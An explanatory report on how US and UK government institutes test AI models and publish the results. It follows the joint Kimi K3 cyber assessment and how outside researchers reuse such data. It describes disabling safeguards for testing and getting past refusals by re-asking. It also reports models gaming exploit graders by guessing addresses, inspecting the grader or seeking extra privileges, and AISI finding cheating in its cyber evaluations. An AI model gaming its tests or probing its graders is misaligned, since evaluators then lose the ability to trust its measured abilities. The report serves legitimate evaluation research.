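# Public release of government AI model evaluations and what it does for safety research

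## Which government bodies test AI models and what they publish

A government evaluation of an AI model is a test, run by or for a state body, of what the model can do, how well its safeguards hold or how it behaves. The two best-known testers are America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. UK AISI is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Both test commercial models, some of them before release. Both have published some of their findings in public reports, which may cover all or only part of an evaluation.

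### How an evaluation works

An evaluation usually gives a model a fixed set of tasks, known as a benchmark, and counts how many it completes. The tasks range from exam questions to practical work. PortBench, which CAISI built, tests whether a model can rewrite command-line software in a different programming language. Testers measure hacking skill on a cyber range, a simulated computer network where the model attempts a multi-step attack. "The Last Ones" is a cyber range that imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to get through. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

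Scores depend heavily on elicitation, meaning the tools, prompts and computing budget an evaluator gives a model to bring out its full ability. In the Kimi K3 test, each attempt at "The Last Ones" had a limit of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. With a smaller budget or worse tools, the same model could look weaker than it is. If a benchmark is on the internet, a developer may have trained a model on it, deliberately or not, which would inflate the model's score. Evaluators therefore keep some tasks secret.

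### What a government tester can get

Anyone with an account can run a benchmark on a released model, but testing a model before its release (pre-deployment evaluation) requires the developer's cooperation. That cooperation is the main advantage government testers have over most outsiders. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (5 May 2026) announces agreements that let CAISI test models before and after public release.

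According to the same announcement, developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. A commercial model will normally refuse to write a working cyberattack, so testers can't tell whether it could. With the refusals and filters turned off, they can measure the most that the model can do. Outsiders can sometimes turn these off themselves if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it, but with a closed model they need the developer's agreement.

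Government testers may also know things about threats that outsiders do not. For example, only someone with a clearance can check a model's answer against classified knowledge of weapons. NIST says the agreements support testing in classified environments. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and they send feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security experts that CAISI convenes from several agencies. UK AISI has similar ties. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

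These government publications differ from a system card, the document in which a developer reports its own and others' tests of a model and chooses what to include. A government test can be independent, meaning that the testers neither built the model nor answer to the company that did. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), on an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, shows how much results can change when someone other than the developer chooses the tests. DeepSeek's own figures put the model level with American models about two months old. On CAISI's tests, which included held-out tasks, it performed about as well as GPT-5, then eight months old. CAISI says that it chose its benchmarks in advance and not by their results. The gap doesn't prove that DeepSeek cheated, since an honest developer may also report the tests on which its model does well.

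### The two institutes since 2023

The US and British institutes were both founded in 2023, and both originally had "safety" in their names. The US government announced its AI Safety Institute that November at the AI Safety Summit in Britain, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. In August 2024 the US institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and it then tested models jointly with its British counterpart before they were deployed.

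Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* describes a new team on criminal misuse and a closer partnership with the national security community. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the American institute as CAISI. A NIST (2026) slide deck from March lists the centre's focus areas, which include supporting the adoption of American AI and tracking competition with China. These aims go beyond safety testing and affect which models CAISI reports on.

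The May 2026 agreements added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies that work with CAISI. CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that later that month the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the new agreements and gave no explanation.

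CAISI changed its name again, probably because of an order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Space.com, *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*). By 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* used the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The older name, CAISI, appears on nearly all of the centre's published work.

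Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model. Transformer points out that no statute sets out CAISI's role and that neither federal officials nor AI companies are legally required to listen to it. UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, though Transformer judges it the more influential of the two within its own government. NIST's web page for the US centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still referred to "voluntary agreements" in late November 2026. According to the page, the centre leads unclassified evaluations and coordinates with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. Executive Order 14409 set up a review of "covered frontier models", meaning models that US agencies judge capable enough to qualify. A House bill that the Science Committee marked up in June 2026 would write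 CAISI's existing role into law.

When access is voluntary, a company that dislikes how a government describes its model can decline to share the next one. Testers have to consider this when they decide what to publish.

Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada also have institutes that test AI models, and the European Union has its AI Office. Several of these bodies work with the US and UK institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to NIST, the network produced a list of key practices and open questions for the field.

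### Budgets and staff

UK AISI has a much larger budget than CAISI, but published estimates of the gap differ. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding.

Most of the difference comes from the American figure. Transformer counts $15 million for CAISI in 2026, which includes the $10 million that Congress appropriated and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund. AISI gives its own funding as £66 million per financial year, or about $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converts £120 million to $161 million. That is 5.9 times $15 million, which matches Transformer's comparison. It is 8.9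 times $10 million, which would make the American budget closer to a ninth of the British one than an eighth. The Associated Press gives no figure for the UK budget, so it may have used another exchange rate or rounded.

The smaller American figure is what Congress provides each year, and the larger one is what CAISI had to spend in 2026, so which ratio is better depends on the purpose. Neither ratio compares spending on tests alone, because UK AISI also pays for research into making models safer, and CAISI also writes guidelines and helps industry with voluntary standards.

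The funding gap between UK AISI and CAISI may widen. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised UK AISI an additional £120 million, and ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) confirms that the Budget included it. The announcement doesn't state how many years the money covers, so it can't simply be added to the annual £66 million. The US House bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million.

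Less information is available on staffing. UK AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff. Transformer says UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff but gives no headcount for either. If the two figures count the same kinds of job, they suggest that CAISI has a few dozen people. Despite CAISI's small size, Transformer describes it as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

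### What comes out of a test

The most detailed publications are reports on a single model. CAISI usually publishes these as a web page of key findings with charts, and some also have a longer document. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on another Chinese open-weight model, is 21 pages long. NIST's shorter *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the main results, which are that the model's cyber skills are similar to those of an American model released in February 2026 and that its safeguards block fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison. Some reports go beyond safety, such as NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, which also covers censorship and download numbers. It found that the model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese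 and 7% in English.

Sometimes two governments publish a joint report. UK AISI and CAISI published one in July 2026 on Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, while the most cyber-capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The testers had disabled the safeguards on the closed American models. Because the report includes these results for comparison, readers who can't test the models this way can still learn something about how they perform without safeguards.

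A trend report combines test results from many models to describe where the technology is heading. The main example is UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025. The encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute* says the report found that AI systems had overtaken PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that had been beyond them. Trend reports are useful to ministers, but a researcher checking one model's score needs a report on that model.

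Both bodies also publish methods papers and software, which can help other testers even when they contain no new results about models. NIST lists a paper on the statistics of evaluating language models (NIST AI 800-3) and another on practices and challenges after deployment (NIST AI 800-4). UK AISI publishes Inspect, a free toolkit for running evaluations, and CAISI used an agent built into Inspect when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro.

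Some government findings reach the public only as a paragraph in a system card. The developer decides how much of the finding to include, and readers seldom see the method. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. That difference is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, since CAISI may have reported problems that the companies left out.

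The government shares its remaining findings only with the company. For example, a tester might tell a developer how it got past a filter so that the developer can fix the filter before release. NIST says its agreements drive "voluntary product improvements", and UK AISI says its access lets it support companies' safety decisions. Outsiders have little chance of checking either claim unless the agency or the company publishes something.

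### More than 40 completed, about five published

In its May 2026 announcement, NIST wrote that CAISI "has completed more than 40 such evaluations", including some of models that were still unreleased. NIST's news list and individual report pages contain seven public reports on named models or model families, five of them from before the announcement. Some later accounts refer to 40 published evaluations, which neither the announcement nor NIST's website supports.

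| Published | Model | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded version) | US and UK institutes jointly |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | US and UK institutes jointly |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | CAISI |
| December 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI |
| 17 July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | CAISI |
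| 23 July 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | CAISI and UK AISI jointly |

Seven is a minimum, because the count leaves out blog posts and methods papers that mention models in passing, and anything that appeared only in a system card. The last two reports came out after 9 June 2026, when news broke that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its model assessments (the 2026 halt).

NIST's count of more than 40 "such" evaluations probably covers only tests done under agreements with developers, since the sentence before it is about those tests. CAISI needed no agreement to test DeepSeek's models or Kimi K2 Thinking, because anyone could download their weights. If so, only the two joint tests of 2024 count, and the public had seen full reports on two of the more than 40 evaluations. If NIST meant every test CAISI had run, the figure is five, or at most about one in eight. Every report in the table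 since the start of 2025 is about a Chinese model.

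## How a model test becomes a public report

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, about six weeks after news of the 2026 halt. It fits on one web page and covers only hacking ability, so it is a convenient case to follow from first access to last correction. The institutes tested the model on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, and on "The Last Ones", the 32-step cyber range. Kimi K3 did much worse on both than the best American models, but better than GLM-5.2, previously the open-weight model with the strongest hacking skills.

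| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest comparison models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% on average |
| Full code execution on ExploitBench | 0 of 41 tasks | 0 of 41 tasks | 20 of 41 tasks on average |
| Average step reached on "The Last Ones" | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Full completions of "The Last Ones" | 1 of 10 attempts | not given | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

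NIST rounds the two Chinese models' ExploitBench scores to 32% and 24% in its text. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the decimals and the American average, which come from the institutes' chart. The completion counts in the last column come from earlier tests of closed models, and NIST doesn't say whether those are the same models as in the rows above.

### Getting access to the model

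Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The institutes couldn't yet download the model, so they tested a hosted copy. NIST says the "specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" limited them to a selection of their cyber tests, but it doesn't say what the difficulty was. The testers may not have wanted to send secret tasks to a server they didn't control.

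A report should identify the exact version of the model, because developers often change a model between the first test and the release. Anthropic's Mythos Preview caused confusion over versions in spring 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that some people who doubted the model's hacking skills were talking about an earlier version, and that the evidence changed once UK AISI and others had tested the April one. UK AISI tested two versions, and its study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer one was the first model to finish both of the institute's cyber ranges.

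For a hosted model, readers also need to know who ran the server. Hosts sometimes save money by serving a compressed copy of a model, which can perform worse than the original. NIST doesn't name Kimi K3's host.

### Turning off the safeguards

The institutes disabled the system-level safeguards on the closed American models because an automatic scorer counts a refusal as a failure. The public versions still have those safeguards.

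Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacking the simulated network. UK AISI also had little trouble with refusals from earlier open-weight models. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, and the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

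The table therefore compares models at or near their full ability. It doesn't show what an ordinary customer could get from each one. A customer who asked a filtered American model to write an exploit might get nothing, while Kimi K3 would try. Someone worried about misuse today would want both sets of results, and a report that gives only one should make clear which it is, as NIST does here.

### Choosing the tasks

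ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks, all involving flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Lee and Brumley (2026, *ExploitBench*) chose V8 because billions of devices use it and its developers have hardened it against attack. Each task supplies a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that later fixed the flaw. The model has to infer the flaw from the patch, rather than discover it unaided, and then build an attack.

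Many earlier benchmarks counted a crash as success. Lee and Brumley instead divide an attack into 16 capabilities, which they arrange in five tiers:

1. The model's code reaches the faulty part of the program.
2. It triggers the flaw, for example by causing a crash.
3. It gains some control over memory inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off area meant to contain the damage.
4. It reads or writes memory outside the sandbox.
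5. It takes control of the program and, at the very top, runs code of the attacker's choice.

The last result is arbitrary code execution, which the table calls "full code execution". Kimi K3 never achieved it, so its 32% score can't mean that a third of its attacks worked and must include credit for intermediate steps. The score isn't a simple count of tasks either, since 13 of 41 would be 31.7% and 14 would be 34.1%. It is probably the average share of the 16 capabilities that the model demonstrated, which is how the benchmark's public leaderboard reports results. NIST's page also charts how many tasks each model took to each milestone, but it labels the score a "success rate" without defining success, so a reader who sees only the percentage could easily misunderstand it.

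The choice of tasks can change which model scores higher. On UK AISI's hardest set of short hacking tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to the Korean outlet Digital Today. On ExploitBench, under the same conditions, Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 18 of 41 flaws and GPT-5.5 on none. Epoch AI attributes part of the confusion about the two models to benchmarks on which both already scored close to the maximum. The different versions of Mythos Preview may also have contributed.

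Readers should also be able to tell whether a model could have seen the answers. The V8 flaws are public, and people have published explanations of how to exploit some of them. Lee and Brumley can't rule out that models memorized this material, but they designed the grader to change the memory layout on every run, so a copied exploit usually fails. In the transcripts they examined, models seemed to recall general techniques rather than finished attacks.

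### Setting the computing budget

Evaluators have to decide when a test ends. "The Last Ones" limits each attempt to 100 million tokens, including what the model reads, its private reasoning and its answers. Lee and Brumley set a limit of 300 turns, each made up of one round of thinking followed by one action. They rejected a time limit because it penalises a model whose provider is slow that day; a two-hour limit on another benchmark had given some models about eight times as many turns as others. They also rejected a spending limit because prices vary so much.

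The same token budget also costs different amounts with different models. AISI calculates that, at advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with a fixed amount to spend could make more attempts with the cheaper models.

Test results depend heavily on how many tokens a model is allowed to use. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model the institute had tested could finish "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens, and that about 8% of its shorter hacking tasks took at least 10 million tokens to solve. The institute also estimated that the leading models succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take a person roughly 2 hours when the budget is 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks that take roughly 14 hours when it is 50 million.

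For this reason McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve that shows how a model's score rises with its budget. If the curve has flattened by the end of the test, more computing power would probably not have helped. If it is still rising, the score is only a lower bound. METR (2026), a research group that measures AI capabilities, similarly considers a raw score good enough when extra spending hardly changes it, but says the measure must otherwise account for spending.

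UK AISI published such curves for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The Kimi K3 page gives the average step at the 100-million-token limit but no curve, so readers can't tell whether the model was stuck by then or had run out of tokens. NIST also gives no turn limit for ExploitBench.

### Running and scoring

The institutes gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at a cyber range called "The Last Ones" and counted the steps it completed each time. Scoring a cyber range is fairly simple because each step leaves evidence in the network. Confirming that a model has written a working exploit is harder, and some benchmarks use another AI model to judge.

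Lee and Brumley use automatic checks instead. To test whether an exploit can read protected memory, for instance, the grader hides a random number there and checks whether the exploit returns it. The grader runs the test three times with different numbers and gives credit only if all three succeed. An exploit that works only some of the time may therefore get no credit.

In 615 runs, the checks caught 429 exploits containing a memory address that the model had guessed or copied from an earlier attempt, and none of these earned credit. In 19 other cases, a model tried to inspect the grader or gain extra privileges on the machine. Two days before the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI published a blog post reporting that models had also cheated in all of its own cyber capability evaluations.

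Errors can also make a model look worse than it is. A broken tool or a refusal can cause a failure that doesn't reflect the model's skill, and AISI warns that a pass rate on its own can hide such faults. Evaluators can find them by reading the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts that found both refusals and faulty use of tools. NIST doesn't say whether anyone checked Kimi K3's transcripts for cheating or technical faults. A sentence on this would have helped, particularly because the claim that Kimi K3 can finish the range depends on one attempt.

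A model's score also depends on how the testers combined repeated attempts. Lee and Brumley run every task three times and count a capability if the model shows it in any of the three. An average over the three would give a lower figure. Both methods are reasonable, since the best result shows what a patient attacker might achieve and the average shows how reliable the model is, but their figures shouldn't be compared. NIST doesn't state how many times Kimi K3 tried each ExploitBench task.

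### Combining scores from different tests

CAISI likes to put many models on one chart, even when they have taken different tests. It uses a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The theory gives every task a difficulty and every model an ability, and the gap between the two determines the odds of success:

odds = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero, so the odds are 1 to 1 and the model succeeds half the time. A second model 400 points higher on the scale has odds of 10 to 1 on the same task, so it succeeds 10 times in 11, or about 91% of the time.

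A 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so its effect on the probability depends on how hard the task is for the weaker model. If the weaker model succeeds 10% of the time, its odds are 1 to 9 and the stronger model's are 10 to 9, or about 53%. If the weaker model succeeds 90% of the time, the stronger model succeeds about 99% of the time. The Decoder describes 400 points as a tenfold increase in the probability of solving a task, which can't be right, because a 50% probability would become 500%.

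A computer estimates the difficulties and abilities together by finding the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. Tasks that only strong models solve get a high difficulty, and models that solve them get a high ability. Because the tests overlap, the method can estimate the ability of a model that took only some of them.

Kimi K3's combined score for hacking rests on ExploitBench alone, while every other model on the chart was tested on more tasks from more areas of hacking. NIST discloses this and draws a wider error bar for Kimi K3. The error bar reflects the small number of tasks, but not the possibility that skill at attacking a browser is a poor guide to skill at, say, cryptography or breaking into websites. If Kimi K3 is unusually weak or strong at browser exploits, its combined score is too low or too high. The cyber range, which isn't part of the combined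 score, offers a partial check, and Kimi K3 finished between GLM-5.2 and the American leaders there too.

NIST refers readers to earlier reports for the full method, and CAISI describes its approach in the appendix to its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The main chart in that evaluation used the same scale, on which 200 points triple the odds, according to the caption (the exact factor is the square root of ten, or about 3.16). But NIST built this chart from 16 benchmarks in five subjects, not from hacking tests alone, so a model's positions on the two charts can't be compared.

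### What ten attempts and 41 tasks can show

Kimi K3 completed the range "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. If the transcript confirms that completion, it is enough to show that the model can finish the range under these conditions, but ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often. An exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate, which covers the true rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 0.3% to 45%.

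Luck also affects the headline. A model with a true completion rate of 5% has a 40% chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts, while one with a true rate of 10% has a 35% chance of never finishing. The press could therefore report the better model as the one that failed.

Comparisons between models face the same limits. Fisher's exact test asks how often chance would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one if both models were equally good. The results for completions are:

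| Comparison | p-value | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 against 7 in 10 | about 0.02 | yes |
| 1 in 10 against 6 in 10 | about 0.06 | narrowly not |

The models with seven and six completions are probably both better than Kimi K3. They differ by a single attempt, which is too little to conclude that only the first is better. Completions alone are weak evidence, and slightly weaker than the p-values suggest, because NIST picked out the best results from at least four models. Lower counts can't separate models at all. According to Digital Today, GPT-5.5 finished twice in ten attempts in UK AISI's first report on it, which is too close to Kimi K3's one completion to tell the two models apart.

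The average number of steps is more informative than the number of completed attempts, because an attempt that stops at step 25 counts for more than one that stops at step 5. The gap between 17 and 28.5 steps is large, but NIST gives no error bar for it and doesn't list the ten results. If the average was exactly 17 and one attempt reached step 32, the other nine averaged a little over 15. Readers can't tell whether those nine all stopped near the same obstacle or stopped at widely different steps. They also can't treat the steps as 320 independent trials, because a model that gets stuck at one step usually never reaches the next.

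ExploitBench gives firmer results. With 0 successes in 41 tasks, the 95% interval for the true rate of full code execution has an upper end of about 9% if the tasks are independent. They probably aren't fully independent, because all 41 flaws are in the same program, V8, and Lee and Brumley found that most models did noticeably better on one class of them. Failing at one task therefore makes failure at a similar one more likely, so the real upper limit is somewhat higher than 9%. This estimate applies only to V8 flaws like these when the model is given the patch, not to software in general.

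Even so, the difference between 0 and 20 on the same tasks is far too big to be a fluke. If two equally good models differed on exactly 20 tasks, the odds of the same model doing better on all 20 would be about two in a million. This is only a rough guide, because the 20 is an average over several models.

NIST uses the phrase "significantly below" for both the exploit results and the cyber range results. It shows 95% intervals for ExploitBench and for the combined score, but reports no statistical test for the range, so "significantly below" is best read as "far below" in the range results.

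### Where the test may understate Kimi K3

Confidence intervals account for chance variation in a model's results, but not for under-elicitation. A thousand attempts with a bad setup would give a very precise but wrong estimate of the model's ability.

In its July study of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, UK AISI writes that its setup "likely slightly underestimates" what open-weight models can do, because the testers made no special effort to optimise it for them. NIST doesn't repeat this warning for Kimi K3, but it very likely applies there too, since the institutes had only a week, a hosted copy and a reduced set of tests.

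A test's setup can change the results considerably. When Lee and Brumley repeated their tests with a few automatic prompts that told a model to submit its work, wrap up or carry on, GPT-5.5 gained some control over memory on 22 flaws instead of 13. Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, went from none to three. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs broke off with technical errors. Giving every model the same setup is therefore fair only in a limited sense, since it may suit some models much better than others.

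None of those changes came close to closing the gap in full code execution. Mythos Preview achieved it on 16 flaws with the prompts and 18 without them. No publicly available model achieved it with or without the prompts, except GPT-5.5, which succeeded on one flaw when run in OpenAI's own coding tool. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the leaderboard in which a model succeeded on two flaws with a proprietary setup. Better elicitation would probably raise Kimi K3's scores, but it is unlikely to explain a difference of 20 tasks.

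The American results may also be too low. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computing power than older ones, so more of it might have helped the leading models most. They also have little room to pull further ahead on the cyber range, where a model that averages 28.5 out of 32 steps can gain at most 3.5 more.

Open weights are another reason to treat a model's score as a minimum. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights after the assessment. Anyone can now retrain the model for hacking or build better tools around it, and no one can withdraw it. UK AISI had said it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis as the other open models once the weights were out, but its blog lists no such report up to late October 2026.

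### Review, publication and correction

Before a report comes out, somebody has to check the analysis, remove details that would help an attacker and approve the text. With a joint report, two governments have to agree. Readers should know who had the power to change the findings and whether the developer saw them first. ExploitBench's public leaderboard is a useful comparison because readers can find out who ran the tests and who checked the results. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say that the company ran its own models and sent the results and transcripts to the benchmark's authors, who verified them.

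NIST does not describe the review for Kimi K3, but it was quick, because the assessment was published seven days after the model's launch. The institutes call their results preliminary, which seems fair. The speed was an advantage because the findings came out four days before Moonshot's planned release of the weights.

The institutes also left out the names of the leading American models. Shen (2026) pointed this out in the subheading of *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Without the names, readers can't look up when those models came out or compare their scores with other tests. They also can't see how many models went into the 76.2% average or how far apart their scores were.

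According to NIST's website, the page went up at 8:00 Washington time and NIST changed it at 13:27 the same day. The current version is marked "Updated August 12, 2026", with no explanation of what changed. The main figures probably stayed the same, because Shen's article of 24 July already gives 32.2% for Kimi K3, and The Decoder's account, apparently from the same week, also matches the current page on the cyber range. The updated page still describes the release of the weights, due by 27 July, as upcoming.

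The change may have been as small as a corrected typo, but researchers who copied a number in July can find out only by comparing the page with an old copy, if they kept one. A dated note explaining what changed and why would make that comparison unnecessary.

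## What outside researchers do with published government evaluations

Outside researchers use published government evaluations to check developers' claims, compare models from different companies, measure how quickly abilities are changing, and borrow the testers' methods. The best evidence of use is a study that names the government data and explains how it used them. A citation is weaker evidence, since authors often cite work they haven't used. An agency's statement that its reports are useful is weaker still.

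### Checking DeepSeek's claims

CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 1 May 2026, gives scores on nine benchmarks in five fields. DeepSeek's own technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), includes two of these benchmarks. Both reports also list scores for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, so a reader can compare the company's figures with the government's. DeepSeek didn't report results for the tests in the last three rows of the table.

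| Benchmark | V4 Pro, DeepSeek's figure | V4 Pro, CAISI's figure | Opus 4.6, DeepSeek's figure | Opus 4.6, CAISI's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90.1% | 90% | 91.3% | 91% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 80.6% | 74% | 80.8% | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | none | 46% | none | 63% |
| PortBench (rewriting software) | none | 44% | none | 60% |
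| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking tasks) | none | 32% | none | 46% |

CAISI ran the model on cloud servers and, according to NIST, reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out a faulty setup. This makes it less likely that a technical mistake explains the model's lower scores on other tests.

The gap on SWE-bench Verified is harder to interpret. NIST says CAISI's scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, tools and token budgets. DeepSeek let its model take up to 500 steps per task, and CAISI stopped each attempt at 500,000 weighted tokens. But Opus 4.6 scored only about two points lower in CAISI's table than in DeepSeek's, while V4 Pro scored more than six points lower. DeepSeek may have tuned its tools to its own model, or CAISI's budget may have suited Opus 4.6 better, but the two tables don't contain enough information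 to tell which.

V4 Pro did well on other parts of CAISI's test. It scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and on FrontierScience, a set of olympiad and PhD-level science problems. The finding that it trails American models by eight months therefore depends on how much each test counts. CAISI gives its five fields equal weight, but hacking and abstract reasoning have one test each, while mathematics has three. As a result, the three tests in the lower part of the table get half the total weight across the nine benchmarks V4 Pro took. A reader who cared mostly about mathematics would find a much shorter lag. CAISI also estimated the hacking score from a subset of the tasks, which makes that score less certain.

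The choice of tests affects CAISI's results far more than chance variation in the scores. CAISI's combined scores are 800 points for V4 Pro, 999 for Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Opus 4.6 therefore has about three times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. If V4 Pro was level with GPT-5, as CAISI found, the best American score rose by about 460 points in eight months, or nearly 60 a month. At that rate, CAISI's error margin of 28 points for V4 Pro equals about two weeks of progress. Using DeepSeek's benchmarks, however, CAISI estimated that the model was two months behind instead of eight.

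DeepSeek's written claim was more modest than that reading. Its technical report puts the model's reasoning "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the leading models. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agent work, in which a model carries out a task in many steps, V4 Pro approached the level of Opus 4.5, which was then about five months old. The company and the government still disagreed, but by less than the gap between two months and eight suggests.

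The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's admission of a 3-to-6-month lag and calls it broadly consistent with estimates that the United States leads China by about seven months. Because this comparison starts from the company's own statement, it is poor evidence that CAISI's report changed anyone's view.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model it chose as the closest match on ability and price. V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. These figures cover only tasks that both models solved, so they leave out money spent on failures.

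### Checking Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and described it as a "leap" in finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave the model to selected organisations through its Project Glasswing programme, so most outsiders couldn't test the claim. UK AISI had access and published its results that month.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag tasks, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at the expert level, where no model had completed any task before April 2025. The other test was a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed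 16.

Mythos Preview didn't finish AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office-network part, so AISI couldn't tell how well it would have handled the industrial equipment. Neither range had anyone defending the network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but couldn't say for sure whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

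People who doubted Anthropic and those who believed it could both find support in these results. Quinn, writing for the technology site DIGIT, used AISI's last caveat to argue that the jury was "still out" on whether the model was as threatening as Anthropic claimed. That was a fair account of what AISI hadn't tested, but a range without defenders also can't show that a model would fail against them. By May, AISI had tested the newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten.

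Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, made much fuller use of the data. In June 2026 it combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into a single index to test whether Mythos Preview was really a leap. The index included UK AISI's cyber ranges and its capture-the-flag tasks, which counted as four benchmarks, one for each difficulty level. Epoch AI took older cyber range scores from a UK AISI paper and read the other values off the institute's published charts.

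On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Much of the jump for Mythos Preview came from four sources: UK AISI's cyber ranges, ExploitBench, a similar benchmark called ExploitGym, and one of Anthropic's own benchmarks. The AISI results came from government testers who don't work for Anthropic.

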